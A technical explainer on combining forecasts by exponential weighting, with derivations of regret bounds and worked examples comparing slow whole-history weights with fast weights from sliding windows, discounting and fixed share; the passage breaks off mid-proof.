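# Combining forecasts with fast weights from recent losses and slow weights from the whole history

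## Combining forecasts and weighting them by past error

Forecast combination merges several forecasts of one quantity into one, usually by averaging them. The forecasts can come from statistical models, weather simulations, neural networks or people. *Forecast combinations* (Wang, Hyndman and colleagues, 2022) traces the idea back at least to 1906, when Francis Galton visited a competition for judging the weight of an ox and found that the average of 787 estimates was very close to the ox's actual weight. A 1969 paper by Bates and Granger turned the idea into a research field. By 2021, about 14% of the forecasting papers in the Web of Science database concerned combinations.

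Some methods of combining forecasts give every forecaster a fixed, equal weight. Others update the weights as errors come in, giving more weight to forecasters with smaller past errors. The weights change slowly if they are based on the whole record of errors and quickly if they are based on only the last few. Some methods compute both kinds of weights and blend them.

### Forecasts, horizons and losses

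A forecast is a numerical estimate of a quantity that will become known later, and its horizon is how far ahead it reaches. Many models forecast every step up to the horizon at once, so a horizon of 96 means the next 96 time steps. A forecaster is any model or person whose forecast enters the combination. Forecasters are called "experts" in online learning, the branch of machine learning that studies predictions made and corrected one after another.

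Once the outcome is known, a loss measures how wrong the forecast was. Absolute error is the size of the miss and squared error is its square, so a forecast of 23 degrees on a day that reaches 20 has an absolute error of 3 and a squared error of 9. Squared error gives large misses disproportionate weight, so one miss of 6 adds as much loss as four misses of 3. The choice of loss also determines which forecast is ideal. Berrisch and Ziel (2021) point out in *CRPS Learning* that squared error suits forecasts of the mean and absolute error suits forecasts of the median. The mean and median differ for something like an electricity price, which is usually low with occasional spikes, so the forecaster who does best under one loss can do worse than others under the other.

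The loss of a forecast for $h$ steps ahead is not known until $h$ steps have passed, so in *From Many Models, One* (2025), a paper on macroeconomic forecasting, the weights at time $t$ depend only on losses up to round $t-h$.

Both kinds of error carry the units of the data, which makes them awkward to compare across series. Percentages look like the obvious cure, but a percentage error divides by the outcome and becomes infinite when the outcome is zero. Hyndman and Koehler (2006), in *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy*, demonstrated the problem on stock returns and lubricant sales, both of which contain exact zeros. They proposed the mean absolute scaled error (MASE) instead. It divides the forecaster's mean absolute error by that of a naive forecast on past data, where "naive" means repeating the last value. For data with a daily or yearly cycle, the textbook section *Evaluating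 forecast accuracy* gives a seasonal version, whose naive forecast repeats the value from one full cycle ago:

$$\text{MASE}=\frac{\text{mean of }|y-\hat y|\text{ over the forecasts}}{\text{mean of }|y_t-y_{t-m}|\text{ over past data}}$$

The symbol $y$ stands for outcomes, $\hat y$ for forecasts and $m$ for the length of the cycle. If a forecaster misses by 1.2 degrees on average and the seasonal naive forecast missed by an average of 1.5 degrees on the past data, the forecaster's MASE is 0.8.

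A MASE above one doesn't necessarily mean the forecaster is bad, because the denominator stays the same however far ahead the forecasts reach. In *Lightweight Online Adaption for Time Series Foundation Model Forecasts*, Lee, Toner and colleagues (2025) tested five foundation models, which are large models pretrained on many time series so that they can forecast new ones without further training. On one set of hourly readings from an electricity transformer, all five had a MASE near 1.5 at a horizon of 30 steps and near 6.8 at 336. MASE therefore works well for comparing forecasters on the same series at the same horizon, but poorly for comparing horizons.

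### Why an average can beat its members

Two forecasters, A and B, predict the temperature on two days when it reaches 20 degrees. On Monday A forecasts 23 and B forecasts 18. Their average, 20.5, has a squared error of 0.25, compared with 9 for A and 4 for B. On Tuesday A again forecasts 23 but B forecasts 22, so both are too high. Their average, 22.5, has a squared error of 6.25, which is worse than B's 4. Over the two days A's squared errors sum to 18, B's to 8 and the average's to 6.5. Although B was closer than A on both days, including A's forecasts reduced the total squared error because the two forecasters' errors on Monday had opposite signs and mostly cancelled.

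An exact identity lies behind this. Let forecaster $k$ issue $f_k$ with weight $w_k$, let the weights sum to one, and let $f=\sum_k w_k f_k$ be the combined forecast. Then

$$(f-y)^2=\sum_k w_k(f_k-y)^2-\sum_k w_k(f_k-f)^2 .$$

The squared error of the combination equals the weighted mean of the members' squared errors minus a term for how much they disagree. *Generalized Ambiguity Decomposition for Understanding Ensemble Diversity* (2013) has a short proof. Each member's error $f_k-y$ equals $(f-y)+(f_k-f)$. Squaring this and taking the weighted sum gives a cross term containing $\sum_k w_k(f_k-f)$, which is zero because $f$ is the weighted average. The remaining terms rearrange into the identity.

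Kang, Cao and colleagues (2020), in *Forecast with Forecasts*, write the disagreement term as a sum over pairs of forecasters. For two forecasters it is $w_Aw_B(f_A-f_B)^2$, which equals ¼ × 25 = 6.25 on Monday and ¼ × 1 = 0.25 on Tuesday. The members' mean squared error is 6.5 on both days, so disagreement accounts for the whole difference between Monday's good combined forecast and Tuesday's mediocre one. *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (2026) applies the same identity to equally weighted averages of AI models' probabilities for yes-or-no questions.

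The identity guarantees that the combination's squared error is never larger than the weighted mean of its members' squared errors, but the combination can still do worse than the best member, as it did on Tuesday. Wang and colleagues note that errors rarely fall on opposite sides of the truth in practice, since forecasters usually learn from overlapping information with similar methods.

### Fixed weights and the exponential rule

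From here on, the combination weights are non-negative and sum to one. The combined forecast therefore always lies between the lowest and highest individual forecasts, as Pfitzner, Wintenberger and colleagues (2025) point out in *Contribution of Expert Aggregation to Temperature Prediction Part I*. So no choice of weights could have produced a forecast of 20 degrees on that Tuesday.

A static ensemble combines forecasts using weights that never change. The weights may be equal, which makes the ensemble an equal average, or fitted once on earlier data. On the two days above, the best fixed weights would have given A about 31% and reduced the summed squared error to 5.5, but nobody could have known those weights on Monday morning. Equal averages are surprisingly hard to beat, partly because they have no weights to estimate. However, a static ensemble cannot respond when one of its members improves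 or breaks down.

Exponential weighting is the standard way to make the weights respond. Pfitzner and colleagues credit it to Vovk in 1990 and to Littlestone and Warmuth in 1994, and it also goes by the name Hedge, after a 1997 paper by Freund and Schapire. All $K$ forecasters start with weight $1/K$. An update step is one occasion on which the combiner recomputes the weights, and it may cover many time steps (200 in the experiments of Lee and colleagues). At update step $\tau$, the combiner multiplies each weight by a factor that shrinks as the forecaster's latest loss $\ell_{\tau,k}$ grows, then divides by the total so that the weights again sum to one:

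$$w_{\tau,k}=\frac{w_{\tau-1,k}\,e^{-\eta\,\ell_{\tau,k}}}{\sum_j w_{\tau-1,j}\,e^{-\eta\,\ell_{\tau,j}}}$$

The constant $\eta$ (eta) is the learning rate, which sets how strongly a difference in loss moves the weights. *Follow the Leader If You Can, Hedge If You Must* (2013) compares this multiplicative update to Bayesian inference, with the old weight as the prior. The two are identical when $\eta$ is 1 and the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to the outcome.

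Applying the update repeatedly multiplies the exponential factors together, which adds up the losses in the exponent. The divisions affect every forecaster alike, so they collapse into a single one at the end. With $L_{\tau,k}$ for the sum of forecaster $k$'s losses up to step $\tau$, the closed form is

$$w_{\tau,k}=\frac{e^{-\eta L_{\tau,k}}}{\sum_j e^{-\eta L_{\tau,j}}}.$$

This is the softmax of $-\eta L_{\tau,k}$, where $L_{\tau,k}$ is the summed loss. The softmax function turns any list of numbers into positive shares that add to one. In *Opening the Black Box*, Attolico (2025) used such weights to combine machine-learning estimates of Singapore's current economic growth.

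With only two forecasters the rule becomes simpler still. Divide A's weight $w$ by B's weight $1-w$. The denominators cancel, leaving $e^{-\eta L_A}/e^{-\eta L_B}$, and taking the logarithm gives

$$\ln\frac{w}{1-w}=-\eta\,(L_A-L_B).$$

The left-hand side is the log-odds of A's weight, and it equals minus the learning rate times the summed loss difference. Solving for the weight gives $w=1/(1+e^{\eta(L_A-L_B)})$. Log-odds of 0, 1, 2 and 4 correspond to weights of 0.5, 0.73, 0.88 and 0.98. Each update adds $-\eta$ times the latest loss difference to the log-odds, so a day that adds the same loss to both forecasters' totals leaves the weights unchanged.

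### Three updates by hand

Let η = 0.5 and let both forecasters start at weight 0.5. At the first update, A's loss is 1.0 and B's is 2.0. A's weight becomes proportional to 0.5 × e^(−0.5) = 0.303 and B's to 0.5 × e^(−1) = 0.184. These sum to 0.487, so A's new weight is 0.303/0.487 = 0.62. Using log-odds takes fewer steps. The loss difference is −1.0, so the log-odds are 0.5, which gives the same weight of 0.62. The other two updates use the same method.

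| Update | Loss of A | Loss of B | Summed difference (A − B) | Log-odds | Weight of A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| start | – | – | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 1.0 | 2.0 | −1.0 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 1.8 | −2.4 | 1.2 | 0.77 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 1.2 | −1.6 | 0.8 | 0.69 |

A does worse than B at the third update and loses some weight, but keeps more than half because of its lead from the first two.

The weights depend heavily on the learning rate, η. The same three pairs of losses would give A a weight of 0.52 with η = 0.05 and 0.9997 with η = 5. Pfitzner and colleagues note that the rule becomes the equal average as η approaches zero, and that as η grows without limit it puts all the weight on the forecaster with the lowest summed loss so far, a strategy known as "follow the leader".

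Since η multiplies a loss, its effect depends on the units of the loss. *Adapting AI Weather Foundation Models to a Changing Climate* (Xiong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses the two-candidate rule, starting from ½, to decide how much of a correction for persistent regional errors to add to the forecasts of the weather model Aurora. Without the correction system, Aurora's mean squared error six hours ahead is about 1,410 for one pressure-related field and about 0.13 for one temperature field. A learning rate that suited one field would not work for the other, so Xiong and colleagues first rescale all losses to lie between 0 and 1.

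The basic rule also scores each forecaster alone, so it ignores the cancelling of errors that made A useful on Monday. B's squared error is 5 lower than A's on both days, and with η = 0.5 two such updates push A's weight below 1%. If such Mondays and Tuesdays kept alternating, exponential weighting would settle on B alone and do worse than the equal average. Pfitzner and colleagues describe a well-known remedy, the "gradient trick". It replaces each forecaster's own loss with a measure of whether that forecaster pulls the combined forecast towards the outcome or away from it, which lets the combiner compete with the best fixed mixture as well as with the best single forecaster.

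### Lasting skill and changed conditions

The closed form adds up losses regardless of when they occurred, so A would still finish at 0.69 if we reversed the order of the three updates in the table. Ignoring order is a strength if the past resembles the present and a weakness otherwise.

Suppose it does, and that A's loss is lower than B's by 0.1 per update on average, with a standard deviation of 1 in the difference on single updates. If the differences are normal and independent across updates, the sum of 10 of them points to the wrong forecaster about 38% of the time, and the sum of 400 does so about 2% of the time. Small but lasting differences in skill only show up in long records, so a combiner that discards old losses will keep giving more weight to forecasters that were only lucky.

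If conditions change after those 400 updates and B becomes the better forecaster by the same 0.1, B needs roughly another 400 updates to erase A's accumulated lead of about 40. Until then, A keeps the larger weight even though B is now more accurate. Such a change in how the data behave is a distribution shift, and economists call an abrupt one a structural break.

Such shifts occur in real data. Xiong and colleagues trained Aurora on weather from 1959 to 1968 and ran it on the years 1969 to 2022. The further the distribution of near-surface temperature had moved from that of the training decade, the larger the unadapted model's errors tended to be. This result covers only one model, and a shift that hurt all forecasters equally would not change the weights. Lee and colleagues, however, found that the ranking of forecasters can also change. On a stretch of electricity-transformer data, the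 foundation model Moirai was ahead in some intervals, and a small linear model, refitted as new data came in, was ahead in others.

Old losses are the best evidence of lasting skill but the least reliable guide when conditions have just changed, and someone combining forecasts can't tell in advance which situation they are in. One response is to drop losses after a fixed time. Météo-France, the French weather service, has for several years combined its temperature forecasts using a relative of exponential weighting over a sliding 60-day window. Lee and colleagues' ELF-Weighter instead computes one weight from the whole history and another from recent losses, and blends them according to how well each has been performing.

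## Slow weights: using every past loss

A slow weight is a combination weight that exponential weighting computes from every loss since the start. With two forecasters, A and B, the slow weight of A after update step $\tau$ is $w^{\text{slow}}_\tau=1/(1+e^{\eta(L_{\tau,A}-L_{\tau,B})})$, the two-forecaster formula from the previous section. Lee and colleagues use this rule for the slow part of the ELF-Weighter, with a foundation model as A and their small linear model as B. The combiner applies $w^{\text{slow}}_\tau$ to its forecasts between steps $\tau$ and $\tau+1$, so each forecast relies only on losses already observed.

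Lee and colleagues justify the rule partly with a theorem from online learning. The theorem limits the combiner's regret, which is its total loss minus the total loss of the best single forecaster in hindsight. The loss must lie between 0 and some maximum $M$ and be convex in the forecast, meaning that the loss of an average of forecasts never exceeds the average of their losses. Absolute and squared error are convex. The theorem holds however the outcomes arise, even if the data change without warning.

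### Deriving the regret bound

The proof below follows Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi's textbook *Prediction, Learning, and Games* (2006), with losses between 0 and $M$ instead of between 0 and 1. It tracks one number, the sum of the unnormalised weights:

$$W_\tau=\sum_{k=1}^{K} e^{-\eta L_{\tau,k}}$$

At the start all summed losses are zero, so $W_0=K$. Every loss then shrinks the total weight. The idea is to bound $\ln(W_T/W_0)$ between an expression containing the best forecaster's loss and one containing the combiner's.

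The lower limit takes one line. A sum of positive terms is at least as large as its largest term, and the largest term belongs to the best forecaster, whose total loss we can call $L^*_T$. Hence

$$\ln\frac{W_T}{W_0}\;\ge\;-\eta L^*_T-\ln K .$$

For the upper limit, look at a single step. Forecaster $k$'s weight going into step $\tau$ is $w_{\tau-1,k}=e^{-\eta L_{\tau-1,k}}/W_{\tau-1}$, which gives

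$$\frac{W_\tau}{W_{\tau-1}}=\sum_k w_{\tau-1,k}\,e^{-\eta\ell_{\tau,k}} .$$

The right-hand side is a weighted mean of $e^{-\eta\ell}$. Hoeffding's lemma, a standard result in probability, limits such means: if a random variable $X$ stays within an interval of width $M$, then $\ln \mathbb{E}[e^{sX}]\le s\,\mathbb{E}[X]+s^2M^2/8$. Treat the weights as probabilities, let $X$ be the loss and set $s=-\eta$. This gives

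$$\ln\frac{W_\tau}{W_{\tau-1}}\;\le\;-\eta\sum_k w_{\tau-1,k}\,\ell_{\tau,k}+\frac{\eta^2M^2}{8}\;\le\;-\eta\,\hat\ell_\tau+\frac{\eta^2M^2}{8},$$

where $\hat\ell_\tau$ is the loss of the combined forecast. The last inequality is where convexity comes in, since $\hat\ell_\tau$ cannot exceed the weighted mean of the members' losses.

Now add up the inequalities for all $T$ steps. On the left, the intermediate values of $W$ cancel and leave $\ln(W_T/W_0)$. On the right, the losses add up to the combiner's total, $\hat L_T$. Setting this against the lower limit and dividing by $\eta$ gives the regret bound:

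$$\hat L_T-L^*_T\;\le\;\frac{\ln K}{\eta}+\frac{\eta M^2T}{8}$$

The term $\ln K/\eta$ is large when $\eta$ is small, because the weights then take a long time to move away from equality. The term $\eta M^2T/8$ grows with $\eta$ and reflects the damage from reacting too strongly to single losses. The two are equal at $\eta=\sqrt{8\ln K/T}\,/M$, which is also where their sum is smallest, and the bound becomes

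$$\hat L_T-L^*_T\;\le\;M\sqrt{\frac{T\ln K}{2}} .$$

Since this grows more slowly than $T$, the average regret per update shrinks towards zero. The number of forecasters has little effect because the bound depends only on its logarithm. *From Many Models, One* also shows that $M$ can be the largest difference between two forecasters' losses at the same step, rather than the largest possible loss.

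### The bound in realistic numbers

With two forecasters, 84 updates and losses of up to 3, the tuned learning rate is 0.086 and the bound is 16.2 in total, or about 0.19 per update. With η = 0.5, the bound would be 0.58 per update. If each update covers 200 time steps, as in the experiments of Lee and colleagues, 84 updates span nearly two years of hourly data.

These amounts are large. On the transformer data mentioned earlier, the foundation models had a MASE near 1.5 at a horizon of 30 steps, and 0.19 is 13% of that. The theorem allows the combiner to be that much worse than the best forecaster, so it cannot explain why the combiner is a few percent better.

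The same mismatch appears in the French temperature forecasts of Pfitzner and colleagues, who combined 11 forecasters at 33 weather stations over roughly 1,250 days. If the squared errors of any two forecasters never differed by more than 25, the squared error of a five-degree miss, then under the tuned bound the combiner's mean squared error could be up to 0.77 above that of the best single forecaster. Exponential weighting had a root mean squared error of 1.27 °C, against 1.37 °C for the best single forecaster at each station and horizon. The combiner's mean squared error was therefore about 0.26 lower, so its regret was negative.

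A better proof wouldn't lower the bound much in general, because Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi show that for absolute error no method can have an asymptotically smaller worst-case regret. The bound is loose on ordinary data because it has to cover every possible sequence of losses, including those chosen to make the combiner do badly. *Follow the Leader If You Can, Hedge If You Must* gives an example. One forecaster's losses are ½, 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on, while the other's are 0, 1, 0, 1, 0. After the first step, the forecaster that is ahead always loses 1 on the next step, so a combiner that follows the leader loses 1 at almost every step, although each forecaster loses only ½ on average. Exponential weighting with η tuned for 84 updates never puts more than about 53% of the weight on the forecaster that is about to lose 1.

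The bound improves for squared error. If forecasts and outcomes lie between 0 and 1 and η is at most ½, then $e^{-\eta\ell}$ is a concave function of the forecast. *Efficient Tracking of Large Classes of Experts* (2011) treats this property separately from ordinary convexity, and absolute error lacks it. Because of the concavity, the weighted mean of $e^{-\eta\ell}$ cannot exceed $e^{-\eta\hat\ell}$, so the proof does not need Hoeffding's lemma and the regret is at most $\ln K/\eta$ for a record of any length. Rescaled to squared errors of up to 3, the bound on total regret for two forecasters is 4.2, or 0.05 per update over 84 updates.

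Assumptions about the data can also give a tighter regret bound, but only over very long records. *From Many Models, One* considers losses between 0 and 1 that are independent over time, where one forecaster is better on average than every other by at least Δ. If the learning rate at step $t$ is $2\sqrt{\ln K/t}$, the expected regret never exceeds $(5\ln K+25)/\Delta$, which is about 305 for $K=3$ forecasters and $\Delta=0.1$. For the same learning rates, Chernov (2010), in *On Theorem 2.3 in "Prediction, Learning, and Games" by Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi*, proved a worst-case bound of $\sqrt{T\ln K}$ after $T$ updates, which is below 305 for about the first 85,000 updates.

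### Best single forecaster versus best fixed mixture

The bound compares the combiner with single forecasters, and even the best of them can be a poor standard, which is a more serious problem than the bound's size.

Suppose A always forecasts 1 too high and B always forecasts 2 too low. Their squared errors are 1 and 4 at every update. The equal average is always 0.5 too low, for a squared error of 0.25, and a fixed mixture with weights of ⅔ on A and ⅓ on B is always exactly right. The slow weight on A rises past ⅔ and tends to 1, because A's summed loss falls 3 further below B's with each update. The combiner's squared error therefore also tends to 1. With η = 0.25, the combiner's squared errors over 84 updates total about 80, while A's total 84. The regret is therefore negative, which easily satisfies the theorem, but the equal average's squared errors total only 21.

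Constant errors are an extreme case, and anyone who noticed them would correct each forecaster. But the plain rule fails in the same way on the alternating Mondays and Tuesdays described earlier, and no choice of η makes it find the best mixture reliably.

### The gradient version

The remedy is the gradient trick mentioned earlier. With $f$ again for the combined forecast, $f_k$ for that of forecaster $k$ and $y$ for the outcome, it replaces the squared error $(f_k-y)^2$ with the pseudo-loss

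$$\tilde\ell_k=2\,(f-y)\,f_k .$$

The factor $2(f-y)$ is the derivative of the combined forecast's squared error with respect to $f$. The weights depend only on differences between forecasters' pseudo-losses, so subtracting $2(f-y)\,y$ from each one leaves the weights unchanged. Each pseudo-loss then becomes $2(f-y)(f_k-y)$, twice the product of the combined forecast's error and the forecaster's error. If the combined forecast was too high, a forecaster that was too low gets a negative pseudo-loss and gains weight relative to one that was too high, even if its error was larger.

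In the example the combined forecast's error is $3w-2$, where $w$ is A's weight. The table shows both versions with η = 0.25.

| Updates so far | Plain rule: weight of A | Squared error | Gradient version: weight of A | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.68 | 0.001 | 0.68 | 0.001 |
| 2 | 0.82 | 0.20 | 0.67 | 0.000 |
| 3 | 0.90 | 0.51 | 0.67 | 0.000 |
| 10 | 0.999 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.000 |

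The first update is the same under both rules because, for two equally weighted forecasters, the difference in pseudo-losses equals the difference in squared errors. After that, the plain rule keeps shifting weight towards A, while the gradient version stops once the combined error reaches zero. The gradient version reaches that point quickly partly because η happens to suit this example. With η = 0.5, the weight overshoots and swings back and forth across ⅔ for many updates.

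When the loss is convex, a regret bound against every single forecaster in pseudo-losses is also a bound against every fixed mixture in real losses. This is because the combiner's loss minus that of any fixed mixture is at most the difference between their pseudo-losses. A mixture's pseudo-loss is the weighted average of its members' pseudo-losses, so no mixture can have a lower total than the best single member. *A Second-order Bound with Excess Losses* (2014) points out that this argument works for any weighting rule with a regret bound for linear losses, not only for exponential weighting. It also works for absolute error, where the derivative is +1 or −1. *Hierarchical robust aggregation of sales forecasts at aggregated levels in e-commerce* (2020) uses it with absolute error for online retail and traces the idea to papers by Kivinen and Warmuth in 1997 and Cesa-Bianchi in 1999.

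If the pseudo-losses lie between $-M$ and $M$, the tuned bound against the best fixed mixture is $M\sqrt{2T\ln K}$, twice the earlier bound against the best single forecaster for the same $M$. Berrisch and Ziel note that, under favourable conditions, a combiner's average shortfall against the best single forecaster can shrink in proportion to $\ln K/t$, but against the best fixed mixture the optimal rate is only $\sqrt{\ln K/t}$. So a combiner with a short record might do better with the plain rule, particularly if its forecasters all tend to err on the same side.

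In the temperature forecasts, the gradient version modestly reduced the root mean squared error of exponential weighting, from 1.27 °C to 1.25 °C. It also reduced the error of MLpol, a relative of exponential weighting that uses a polynomial in place of the exponential, from 1.38 °C to 1.24 °C. The equal average had an error of 1.41 °C, and the best fixed mixture in hindsight had 1.23 °C. The best fixed mixture was still significantly more accurate than gradient-based exponential weighting for about 80% of the combinations of station and horizon.

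### Choosing the learning rate

The tuned η depends on $T$ and $M$, which are both unknown at the start. Chernov's schedule removes the need to know $T$, but its bound is about 1.4 times as large. Pfitzner and colleagues warn that any η designed for the worst case may be too cautious for weather, which isn't adversarial. Following the leader is less cautious, but it doesn't always do better. *From Many Models, One* combined 1,000 randomly generated neural networks to forecast US economic growth over 48 quarters. With one type of network, following the leader had a mean squared error of 0.66 relative to a constant forecast, compared with 0.84 for exponential weighting with a constant η and 0.92 for the equal average. When the networks also differed in how strongly their training penalised large coefficients, following the leader got 0.90 and the constant η got 0.70.

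AdaHedge, the method proposed in *Follow the Leader If You Can, Hedge If You Must*, adjusts η to the losses as they arrive. The proof above used Hoeffding's lemma to bound the gap between the weighted mean loss and $-\tfrac1\eta\ln\sum_k w_k e^{-\eta\ell_k}$ by its worst case, $\eta M^2/8$ at each step. AdaHedge measures the actual gap, adds it to a running total and sets η to $\ln K$ divided by that total. The learning rate therefore starts high and falls only as the measured gaps accumulate. Multiplying all the losses by a constant leaves the weights unchanged, so the units of the losses don't matter. In the two economic tests above, AdaHedge scored 0.71 and 0.63, which was close to the best score in one test and the best in the other.

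Bernstein Online Aggregation (BOA) gives each forecaster its own learning rate, which falls as the squared differences between the forecaster's loss and the weighted mean loss accumulate. A forecaster with erratic results thus gets a lower rate than a steady one. BOA also adds a penalty proportional to the latest squared difference. Pfitzner and colleagues recommend BOA, whose gradient version had an error of 1.24 °C in their test, but its advantage over exponential weighting with a self-tuned η was statistically significant for only 0.2% of station–horizon combinations.

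### The lag after a reversal

Even with these refinements, the slow weight responds slowly when the better forecaster changes. Suppose η = 0.5 and A's loss is 0.1 lower than B's at each of 80 updates. The summed difference reaches −8, the log-odds reach 4 and A's weight reaches 0.98. Then B becomes better by the same 0.1 per update.

| Updates since the reversal | Log-odds of A | Weight of A |
|---|---|---|
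| 0 | 4 | 0.98 |
| 20 | 3 | 0.95 |
| 40 | 2 | 0.88 |
| 60 | 1 | 0.73 |
| 80 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 120 | −2 | 0.12 |

After 40 updates in the new conditions, A still has 88% of the weight.

The log-odds are zero when the summed losses are equal, whatever η is, so a higher learning rate does not make the weights equal any sooner. With η = 5, A's weight would stay above 99% for the first 70 updates after the reversal and then fall quickly. With η = 0.05, it would fall slowly from 60%. In both cases it would reach 50% at update 80. It would also do so under AdaHedge, which multiplies the same summed difference by a changing η. The weights would become equal sooner only if B's advantage after the reversal were larger. If B were better by 0.2, they would be equal after 40 updates.

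We can estimate how much loss the lag adds by using the weighted mean of the two losses as a cautious stand-in for the loss of the combined forecast. In the first 80 updates, the slow weight's total loss is 1.4 above A's, while the total for equal weights is 4.0 above A's. In the next 80, the slow weight's total is 6.7 above B's, and the total for equal weights is again 4.0 above. Over the whole period, the slow weight's total is 8.05 above that of a combiner that switched from A to B at the right moment, and the total for equal weights is 8.00 above. The slow weight's advantage from favoring A in the first half was about as large as its extra loss from adjusting late in the second.

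The regret bound does not reveal the slow weight's failure to switch, because it compares the slow weight with a single forecaster that stays fixed throughout. A and B have the same total loss after 160 updates, and the slow weight's total is only 0.05 higher, so its regret against the best single forecaster is almost zero.

Pfitzner and colleagues observed this lag in weights on real temperature forecasts. Their 11 forecasters included several from a probabilistic weather model, one of them deliberately set so low that the temperature should fall below it only one time in ten. Such low forecasters do badly on average. But during a ten-day spell one December in Chamonix, in the French Alps, two of them were the only forecasters close to the observed temperatures, because all the others were too warm. All four weighting methods in the test, including BOA and gradient-based exponential weighting,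 kept the weights of these two near zero throughout, because ten good days could not make up for the losses they had accumulated over hundreds of earlier days.

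## Fast weights: using recent losses only

In *The Combination of Forecasts* (1969, reprinted in Granger, 2001), Bates and Granger combined two sets of forecasts of airline passenger data and compared several methods of deriving the weights from past errors. Any such method requires a choice of how far back to count errors. A fast weight uses only recent losses, while a slow weight uses the whole history and so lags after a reversal.

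Clemen and Winkler (1986), in *Combining Economic Forecasts*, tried two ways of favouring recent errors when combining four econometric forecasts of US gross national product. One used only the errors from the last 5, 10, 15 or 20 quarters. The other gave older errors less influence, and at the fastest rate an error's influence halved with every quarter of age. They reasoned that older errors help to stabilise the weights only while conditions stay the same.

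### Three ways to forget

Let $d_\tau=\ell_{\tau,A}-\ell_{\tau,B}$ be the latest difference between the losses of forecasters A and B, and let $D_\tau$ be the running total of these differences. The log-odds of A's weight are $-\eta D_\tau$. For the slow weight, $D_\tau=D_{\tau-1}+d_\tau$, so the total includes every past difference in full.

A sliding window keeps only the last $B$ differences (the italic $B$ is a number of updates and has nothing to do with forecaster B). Each update adds the newest difference and removes the one that has become too old:

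$$D_\tau=D_{\tau-1}+d_\tau-d_{\tau-B}$$

The ELF-Weighter of Lee and colleagues uses a fast weight of this type. They describe it as using the last $B$ update steps, but their formula sums the $B+1$ losses from step $\tau-B$ to step $\tau$. With $B=5$ the window holds six losses, as in the examples below.

Exponential discounting multiplies the old total by a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 before adding the new difference:

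$$D_\tau=\gamma D_{\tau-1}+d_\tau$$

A difference from $n$ updates ago then counts $\gamma^n$ times as much as the newest one. These factors add up to $1+\gamma+\gamma^2+\dots=1/(1-\gamma)$, which is the effective memory. A discount factor of 5/6 gives an effective memory of six updates, and 0.99 gives 100. Discounting is equivalent to raising each old weight to the power $\gamma$, which pulls the weights towards equality, before applying the usual exponential factor. Berrisch and Ziel write the same recursion with a forgetting rate of $1-\gamma$, and note that the best rates are usually close to zero.

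The third method, fixed share, comes from Herbster and Warmuth (1998), in *Tracking the Best Expert*. It doesn't discard losses at all. Instead, it prevents any weight from getting too close to zero. Cesa-Bianchi, Lugosi and colleagues (2012), in *Mirror Descent Meets Fixed Share (and feels no regret)*, write it as two steps. The first is the ordinary exponential update, which turns the weights $w_{\tau-1,k}$ into provisional weights $v_{\tau,k}$. The second takes a small share $\alpha$ from everyone and divides it equally among the $K$ forecasters:

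$$w_{\tau,k}=\frac{\alpha}{K}+(1-\alpha)\,v_{\tau,k}$$

No weight can fall below $\alpha/K$. With $\alpha=0$ the rule gives the slow weight, and with $\alpha=1$ it gives the equal average. Berrisch and Ziel therefore classify fixed share as a shrinkage method, which moves an estimate part of the way towards a safe default.

When the weights are nearly equal, fixed share with $\alpha=0.01$ has almost the same effect as a discount factor of 0.99, since both shrink the log-odds by about 1% per update. They differ when one forecaster dominates. At a weight of 0.98, the log-odds are about 4. Discounting reduces them by 0.04, while fixed share reduces them by about 0.24. Fixed share therefore behaves much like the slow weight when the weights are close, and pulls them together strongly only when one becomes extreme.

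### The same reversal with all three

The table shows A's weight under each method for the reversal in the previous section, where η = 0.5 and A has an advantage of 0.1 per update for the first 80 updates, after which B has the same advantage. The methods use a window of six losses, a discount factor of 5/6 and a fixed share of α = 0.01. The last row gives the extra loss over all 160 updates relative, as before, to a combiner that switched at the right moment.

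| Updates since the reversal | Slow weight | Window of 6 | Discount factor 5/6 | Fixed share, α = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.98 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 0.98 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.87 |
| 6 | 0.98 | 0.43 | 0.48 | 0.84 |
| 20 | 0.95 | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.68 |
| 40 | 0.88 | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| 80 | 0.50 | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.15 |
| Total extra loss | 8.05 | 6.89 | 6.94 | 5.53 |

The window reaches equal weights after three updates and finishes adjusting after six, when the last loss from the old conditions drops out. Discounting passes equal weights just before the fourth update but takes longer to finish adjusting, because old losses shrink but never reach zero. Fixed share needs 34 updates, far more than the window but less than half of the slow weight's 80.

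The length of A's lead also matters less under these methods. If A had been better for 800 updates instead of 80, the slow weight would take 800 updates to return to equality. The window would still take three, and fixed share would take at most 36, because A's weight levels off at 0.91. At that point, equal sharing returns as much weight to B at each update as B loses through its worse forecasts. B's weight is then 0.09, far above the guaranteed floor of 0.005.

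Fixed share has the lowest total in this example because it can put 90% of the weight on the better forecaster. The window's weights are 0.57 and 0.43 for most of both halves, so favoring the better forecaster reduces its total only slightly. Its total is only 14% lower than the 8.00 an equal average would have had.

The window and discounting also differ in how they treat a single large loss. Suppose the weights are equal and A's loss is 4 higher than B's at one update, after which the two forecasters do equally well. With the window, A's weight drops to 0.12, stays there for six updates, and then jumps back to 0.50 when the large loss leaves the window. Discounting gives the same drop but a gradual recovery, with weights of 0.16, 0.20 and 0.24 at the next three updates.

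### What fixed share guarantees

The regret bound for slow weights compares the combiner with a single fixed forecaster. Herbster and Warmuth used a comparator that is harder to match. They divided the record into segments, chose the best forecaster for each segment in hindsight, and added up those forecasters' losses on their segments. The combiner's total loss minus that sum is the switching regret, also called tracking or shifting regret.

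One could bound it by brute force, treating every possible sequence of choices as a separate forecaster and applying ordinary exponential weighting to all of them. With two forecasters, 160 updates and at most one switch, there are 320 such sequences, and the bound from the previous section, $M\sqrt{(T/2)\ln K}$, is 21.5 for losses that differ by at most $M=1$. This becomes impractical when more switches are allowed, because the number of sequences grows too quickly. Fixed share gets nearly the same guarantee with one weight per forecaster.

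The proof in Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues starts from the same use of Hoeffding's lemma as before. For any forecaster $k$, it gives

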